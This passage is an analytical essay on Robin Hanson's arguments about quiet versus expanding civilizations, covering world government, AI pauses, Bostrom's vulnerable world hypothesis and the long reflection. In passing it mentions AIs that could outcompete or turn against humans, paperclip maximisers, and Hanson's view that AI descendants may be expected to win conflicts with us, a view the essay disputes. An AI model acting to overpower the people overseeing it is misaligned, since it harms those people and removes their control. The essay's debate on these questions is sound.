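Governance only has to be part of the filter, so Hanson's argument doesn't require it to stop every civilization. The grabby aliens team estimated about one grabby civilization per million galaxies. If each galaxy has 10^11 stars, roughly as many as a large galaxy like ours, only one star in 10^17 produces a grabby civilization. Suppose governments stop 999 of every 1,000 civilizations that reach humanity's stage. Governance then supplies a factor of 10^3, or three of the 17 orders of magnitude. The other 14 can come from the origin of life, complex cells and whatever else makes civilizations rare. The team's paper uses a smaller average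 galaxy, which lowers the total from 17 orders of magnitude to 14, but governance still supplies three.

On these numbers, a thousand civilizations like ours arise in every million galaxies, and one of them escapes. Alexander's exceptions are the grabby civilizations, which are too far away for us to see.

A filter can thus be a small part of the total and still make humanity unlikely to expand. A filter of three orders of magnitude would leave us a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding. One that stopped 80% of civilizations, as in the earlier illustration, would supply only about 0.7 of an order of magnitude and leave us a one-in-five chance.

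Stopping 999 civilizations in 1,000 is much harder than stopping four in five. In the model of repeated attempts, lock-in would have to be 999 times as likely as escape, so with g still at 8%, c could be no more than about 0.008%. Differences between species make it harder still. If one intelligent species in ten is too quarrelsome ever to accept a common government, and these species all expand, governance can't stop more than nine in ten civilizations, however long governments last among the other species.

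A reader of Hanson's Overcoming Bias post suggested that quarrelsome species might not expand either, because a civilization may need enough cooperation to leave its solar system. Too much cooperation, however, could leave it unable to face new challenges. If few species fall between these extremes, coordination could be a large filter overall, with world government accounting only for the species that cooperate too much. Hanson's trends come from one species on one planet, so they are very weak evidence of how many others would follow the same path.

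### Other reasons for an empty sky

Perhaps so few people would want to settle other stars that no government would have to forbid it. Hanson told the reader who brought up the cost of starships that it could fall a great deal over the coming millennia. The reader replied that the communication delay would not. Settlers might wait five years for every message from the rest of their culture, and people are becoming less willing and less able to live apart from it. After another thousand years of growing dependence, they might be no more able to leave than mitochondria are to leave our cells. Hanson welcomed the delay because it would keep the colonies' cultures separate.

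One voyage might not be enough to spread life widely. Another reader pointed out that life stays confined to a small region if each colony founds fewer than one new colony on average. If the average were 0.8, for example, the spread would stop after about five settlements, including the first. This would weaken Hanson's claim that a single escape undoes every earlier success.

But the average could change, because colonies that were keener to expand would found more colonies, and their descendants might inherit that keenness. Hanson relied on this kind of selection in 1998. Without enforcement, lack of interest would keep a civilization quiet only if it persisted in every group for as long as anyone was able to leave. It could more plausibly help Hanson's world government, since a ban would be easier to maintain if few people wanted to break it.

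A civilization might also spread across many star systems and remain hard to see. It could build little that is visible from far away, allow life to arise, and step in only when a new civilization threatened to become a rival. It might do this to study younger civilizations, to hide from dangerous ones, or to keep its own members few and close enough to stay united. We could be living inside its region without knowing it. Such a civilization would not be quiet in the sense that Hanson and his colleagues use, because it would control a vast region.

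A civilization that expands while staying hidden has to leave most of its stars' energy unused, because surrounding a star with collectors to capture that energy would make the civilization visible. Rivals that don't hide might then outgrow it. Hidden expansion also wouldn't explain why humanity appeared so early, unless the expanding civilization eventually stopped new life from arising.

Above all, such a government would have to keep every distant settlement obedient, which Hanson considers nearly impossible. If the onboard overseers Forethought proposed could do this, even a united civilization could spread, and the sky might look just as empty.

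## Does regulating AI lead toward a quiet civilization, and would that be a loss?

Hanson thinks people may already be choosing a quiet future, one technology at a time. He argued this in 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He opposed the pause and said he would do so even if governments could enforce it everywhere.

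### Quiet by consensus

The route he described doesn't need a world government, at least at first. It starts with national policies converging, as in *Will World Government Rot?*, and he added that the elites who agree on a policy shame anyone who tries something else. His examples this time were nuclear energy, medical ethics and Covid policy, and he counted human genetic engineering as another technology that humanity had decided to leave alone. Nobody has to force this on the public, because people like the idea of countries talking through problems such as overfishing and global warming instead of fighting.

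Hanson thinks such a world could last for thousands of years, with people ruling out one thing after another, until somebody could send a colony to another star. Everyone would know that allowing the colony to leave would end their ability to decide things together. In this account, colonization is banned less because a government wants to protect its control than because people have grown fond of their habit of agreement.

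His Covid example is weak because Sweden and China followed very different policies. His genetic engineering example is better, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins despite the consensus, and a Chinese court later jailed him. The norm survived that violation, but a ban on starships might not survive one, so even this route would probably end in enforcement.

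### Why a pause might not end

Hanson says the world turned against nuclear energy around 1970. Regulators still allowed reactors, but they let safety requirements rise until nuclear power could never become cheaper than the alternatives. Suppose engineers found a way to build a reactor for a fifth less. Under a rule that any spare money should go into safety, the saving would be spent on extra safeguards and the electricity would cost the same as before.

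Hanson expects the same with AI, because no safety test can remove people's fear that AIs will differ from us, want other things and outcompete us. A test might show that a particular model doesn't lie, but not that its successors will never become strange, and Hanson thinks they will. In 2023 he therefore expected that people wouldn't get the reassurance they wanted for decades at least. A six-month pause would teach researchers little, he thought, and would mainly give governments time to pass a law prolonging it. He opened a post that May, *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, by asking readers to imagine people forever preventing any AI that might take control.

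Pauses do sometimes end when the fear is narrower. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. They were worried that dangerous microbes would escape, and sealed laboratories and weakened strains addressed much of that risk. Some worries about AI are similarly narrow, such as whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and tests can at least partly answer them. Hanson's forecast applies best to people who object to having successors at all.

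In *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claims more broadly that nobody has seen a committee use its power to hold back a big change until the change looked good, and then allow it. He says committees have typically just blocked the change, and outside forces have later unblocked it. When a reader asked for an example of an indefinite block, Hanson named nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that the United States, China and France each run dozens of reactors, and Hanson replied that the potential was vastly larger. That reply makes his claim hard to test, because almost any technology could have spread faster than it did.

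The remark about outside forces helps Hanson's argument more. His main evidence against blocking change is that regions that blocked it fared worse than others. One reader objected that a global pause would leave no other region to compare with, so the regional record may not apply. That is true, but the lack of a comparison would also make a mistaken pause harder to notice and end.

Another reader saw a bias in the track record Hanson cites. If opponents of a change tend to win when they are right, the worst changes never happen, and the changes that did happen will look better than the full set of proposals. The record can't show how many disasters people avoided by rejecting changes.

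Hanson also doubts that a worldwide pause could work. He told Bankless that the basic software was already public. A limit on billion-dollar projects might stop Google or OpenAI, which are large and easy to watch, but many cheaper projects would continue. If only some countries took part, the main effect would be to give away the American lead. By 2026 he was calling the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge".

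Current American proposals to slow AI differ in whether their restrictions would expire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as the magazine Reason reported in November. It has not become law. Amodei's delay would become Hanson's indefinite block only if officials kept extending it, whereas a ban would last until it was repealed. Officials do sometimes lift restrictions. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they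 were back on 1 July.

### From one technology to every starship

Even a permanent ban on advanced AI would fall far short of a ban on leaving the solar system. Hanson lists only a few blocked technologies, and he chose them because people blocked them. In his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he points out that people never much feared computers and hardly restrained them, and that computing progressed more than any other field. Someone in 1975 who took the limits on nuclear reactors as the start of a general retreat from technology would have been wrong about personal computers and the internet. The record fits a public that fears particular technologies at least as well as it fits one moving toward forbidding everything.

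Growth could also continue without smarter AI. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends accepting the loss of a familiar world in exchange for prosperity, as earlier generations did. A reply estimates that if AI intelligence stopped improving in 2027, economic growth would still accelerate to comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses. At 5% a year, an economy grows about 130-fold in a century, and a civilization that rich might well be able to afford starships.

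Some advocates of a halt don't expect it to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that probably nobody can stop AI research completely, because researchers would find cheaper methods or somebody would get around the ban. It favours delaying AI, perhaps by several decades, during which genetic engineering might produce much smarter people. That plan depends on a technology that Hanson says the world has already turned down.

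Precedent is therefore a weaker reason than enforcement to expect that regulating AI would lead to limits on interstellar expansion. An authority that could find every unauthorized AI project on Earth could easily find a starship under construction, and it might keep its inspectors after the danger from AI had passed.

A lasting ban on AI could also keep people at home without any law about spaceflight. Hanson expects our descendants to be almost entirely artificial within a thousand years. In a 2015 post reprinted in *Our Future*, he argues that humans are more fragile in space than smart robots and need a larger group to sustain a civilization there. If only humans could go, settling another star would be much harder, and perhaps nobody would manage it.

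Hanson's theory of cultural drift gives him a further reason to dislike controls on AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism govern much of the world of AIs, even though they resist letting it govern more of their own. Competition among AIs could then restore the selection that human cultures have lost. He fears that people will instead leave the drift uncorrected, either by passing laws that tie AIs to human culture or by growing so fond of AIs that they protect them from the market.

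But leaving AI unregulated wouldn't guarantee that a civilization avoids a quiet future. As Assadi argued, AI might make institutions far more durable, including a world government that forbids anyone to leave. A given rule could make such a government more or less likely depending on who ends up with power, which Hanson's comparison with nuclear energy can't settle.

### What expansion would cost

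In the Quillette essay, Hanson used a ban on leaving Earth as an example of an obvious mistake. The argument for the ban would be that space is much bigger than Earth, so space people will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone here. Hanson objects that there are no space people yet, only descendants who might become them. He sees AIs as descendants too, because we make them from our texts, they take on our culture, and culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does. He thinks we should treat them with the indulgence people usually show their descendants, and expect them to differ from us, disagree with us and win conflicts with us.

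He supports this by saying that natural selection doesn't favour putting your own generation ahead of later ones. That may explain why parents make sacrifices, but it doesn't establish what people should value. Calling AIs descendants also doesn't make them safe. When a reader objected that evolution is full of cases like descendants killing their ancestors, Hanson replied that expecting something means giving it more than a 50% chance. Most people would want precautions against being killed even if the chance were much lower.

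Hanson acknowledged on Bankless that the downside of expansion and its technologies is "literally alienation". We already live in a world that our ancestors would find alien and that we aren't built for. Our descendants could change themselves to suit their own world, but then they would be even less like us. They would compete, pushing some groups aside and possibly fighting wars. They would take apart the planets and stars they reached, sometimes wastefully, and erase a universe that had been untouched since long before people existed. Hanson would still rather let this happen, because he thinks continued growth and better technology can take us enormously far.

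If the grabby aliens model is right, staying home wouldn't keep the universe untouched. Hanson says of the empty space between civilizations that "you either grab it or somebody else does". Another civilization would reach our region in about a billion years and rebuild it.

That is a fair answer to someone who wants to preserve distant nature forever, though a billion years of preservation may still seem worth having. It also makes staying quiet a smaller loss, because if others will fill the space, humanity's absence mainly changes who lives there rather than whether anyone does. Someone who doesn't mind how strange the inhabitants are then needs a reason to prefer our descendants to the aliens, and Hanson's is that they descend from us. Someone who cares more about friendship or art surviving also has a reason to want our descendants out there, but may want limits on how far they can change,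 which Hanson opposes.

### Governing before leaving

Hanson treats strong global control as the danger, but Bostrom has argued that the world may need it to survive. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or gray, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing dangerous acts by individuals and states. The paper defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

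One of Bostrom's examples is a world where anyone can make a nuclear explosion from common materials. Punishing people afterwards would be useless, so a government would have to stop every attempt in advance. He describes a system in which everybody wears a device that constantly records sound and video, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious acts. If even one country refused to take part, the result could be fatal.

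Critics answer that other inventions can remove a danger, as better vaccines do for engineered diseases. In the simplest case, with one black ball and one antidote in the urn, drawing them one at a time gives an even chance of disaster, and drawing both together gives none. Faster progress on many fronts would then be safer. But this holds only if an antidote exists and people can deploy it in time. The critics also worry that a government with such powers would itself be a catastrophic risk, which is close to Hanson's view.

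Settling other stars could help if the danger were confined to one planet, since a colony would survive the ruin of Earth, but it would make matters worse if a single colony could endanger all the others. In *Our Future*, Hanson discusses an example from the novelist Charles Stross, in which one malicious civilization launches a self-copying probe that builds lasers and destroys every planet showing signs of technology. A colony could launch such a probe too. Anyone who takes this risk seriously has a reason to set up effective government before the first ship leaves, because nobody can recall the ship afterwards. One way to do this would be to put an overseer aboard every probe, as Forethought proposes.

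Hanson found Stross's case unconvincing as a large filter, because copies that sometimes switched to rapid growth would tend to outcompete those that only destroyed. He also argues that long-range beam weapons work only against targets whose position the attacker can predict, so an expanding civilization would keep its valuable resources moving unpredictably. People who stay on Earth wouldn't have this defense, since the planet's orbit is predictable thousands of years ahead and they can't move it out of the way.

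### Waiting to decide

The long reflection is a gentler case for not spreading to the stars for now. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, quotes the Global Priorities Institute's description of it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilization works out what is ultimately of value, possibly before deciding whether to do so. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. *The Long (Self-)Correction* presents the related idea that people are still too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and unaware of how bad they are, and that they would need a long time to correct this.

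The delay itself makes little difference on a cosmic scale. Suppose our descendants could otherwise expand for a billion years before meeting a grabby civilization. Starting a million years late would reduce the distance they reached by at most 0.1%, and the volume by about 0.3%. But a 10% chance that the reflection never ended would make the expected loss more than thirty times as large. If staying home forever had no value by comparison, the reflection would have to make the settled future about 11% better to justify that risk.

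In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that small choices across a society add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it would amount to world government. He expects that people would get used to a static world of discussion and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

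Another objection, noted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection*, is that making the world safe enough for reflection might itself require irreversible decisions about global governance and space colonization. The reflection was meant to postpone those decisions. If advanced AI arrives within a century or two, a reflection lasting many centuries may also come too late to guide it.

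A defender of a long reflection can answer that most of human history was fairly static, so a slow-changing society need not be as unnatural as Hanson suggests. That makes a long reflection easier to imagine, but also harder to end. A reflection that held back only starships and let people change everything else would avoid much of Hanson's complaint, but it would still need a worldwide ban on leaving for other stars and somebody with the power to lift it.

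### Spread and welfare

For people who care mainly about welfare, a civilization's size matters only because of the lives in it. Expansion across a billion galaxies could be very good or very bad, depending on whether those lives are happy or miserable. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* considers AI and space colonization from this perspective, with suffering as its main concern. A civilization could also be loud and contain nobody whose life matters. One of Hanson's readers feared a universe of "paperclip maximisers", AIs that would count as a success in the grabby aliens model but would turn everything into some worthless product and eliminate all competition.

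Hanson himself has described how expansion could go badly. In a 2022 post reprinted in *Our Future*, he imagines young grabby civilizations that fear meeting a stronger neighbour a billion years later. If military resources are easy to move quickly but hard to convert back to civilian use, and if attackers can overwhelm defenders, each civilization might tax its interior heavily to build forces at the border. Two equally prepared neighbours would have wasted most of that effort. He thinks this buildup could consume perhaps the vast majority of all available resources, which might otherwise support "far more meaningful peaceful lives".

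His critics on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he didn't much mind such outcomes. They pointed to *The Age of Em*, his book about a competitive economy of emulated human minds, and thought such an economy would contain very little of what people now value. Hanson replied that he has values too, and that such a world would probably contain more of what he values than today's does. He would prefer that world, without constraints, to a reflection that never ended, and he wasn't very confident that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve it.
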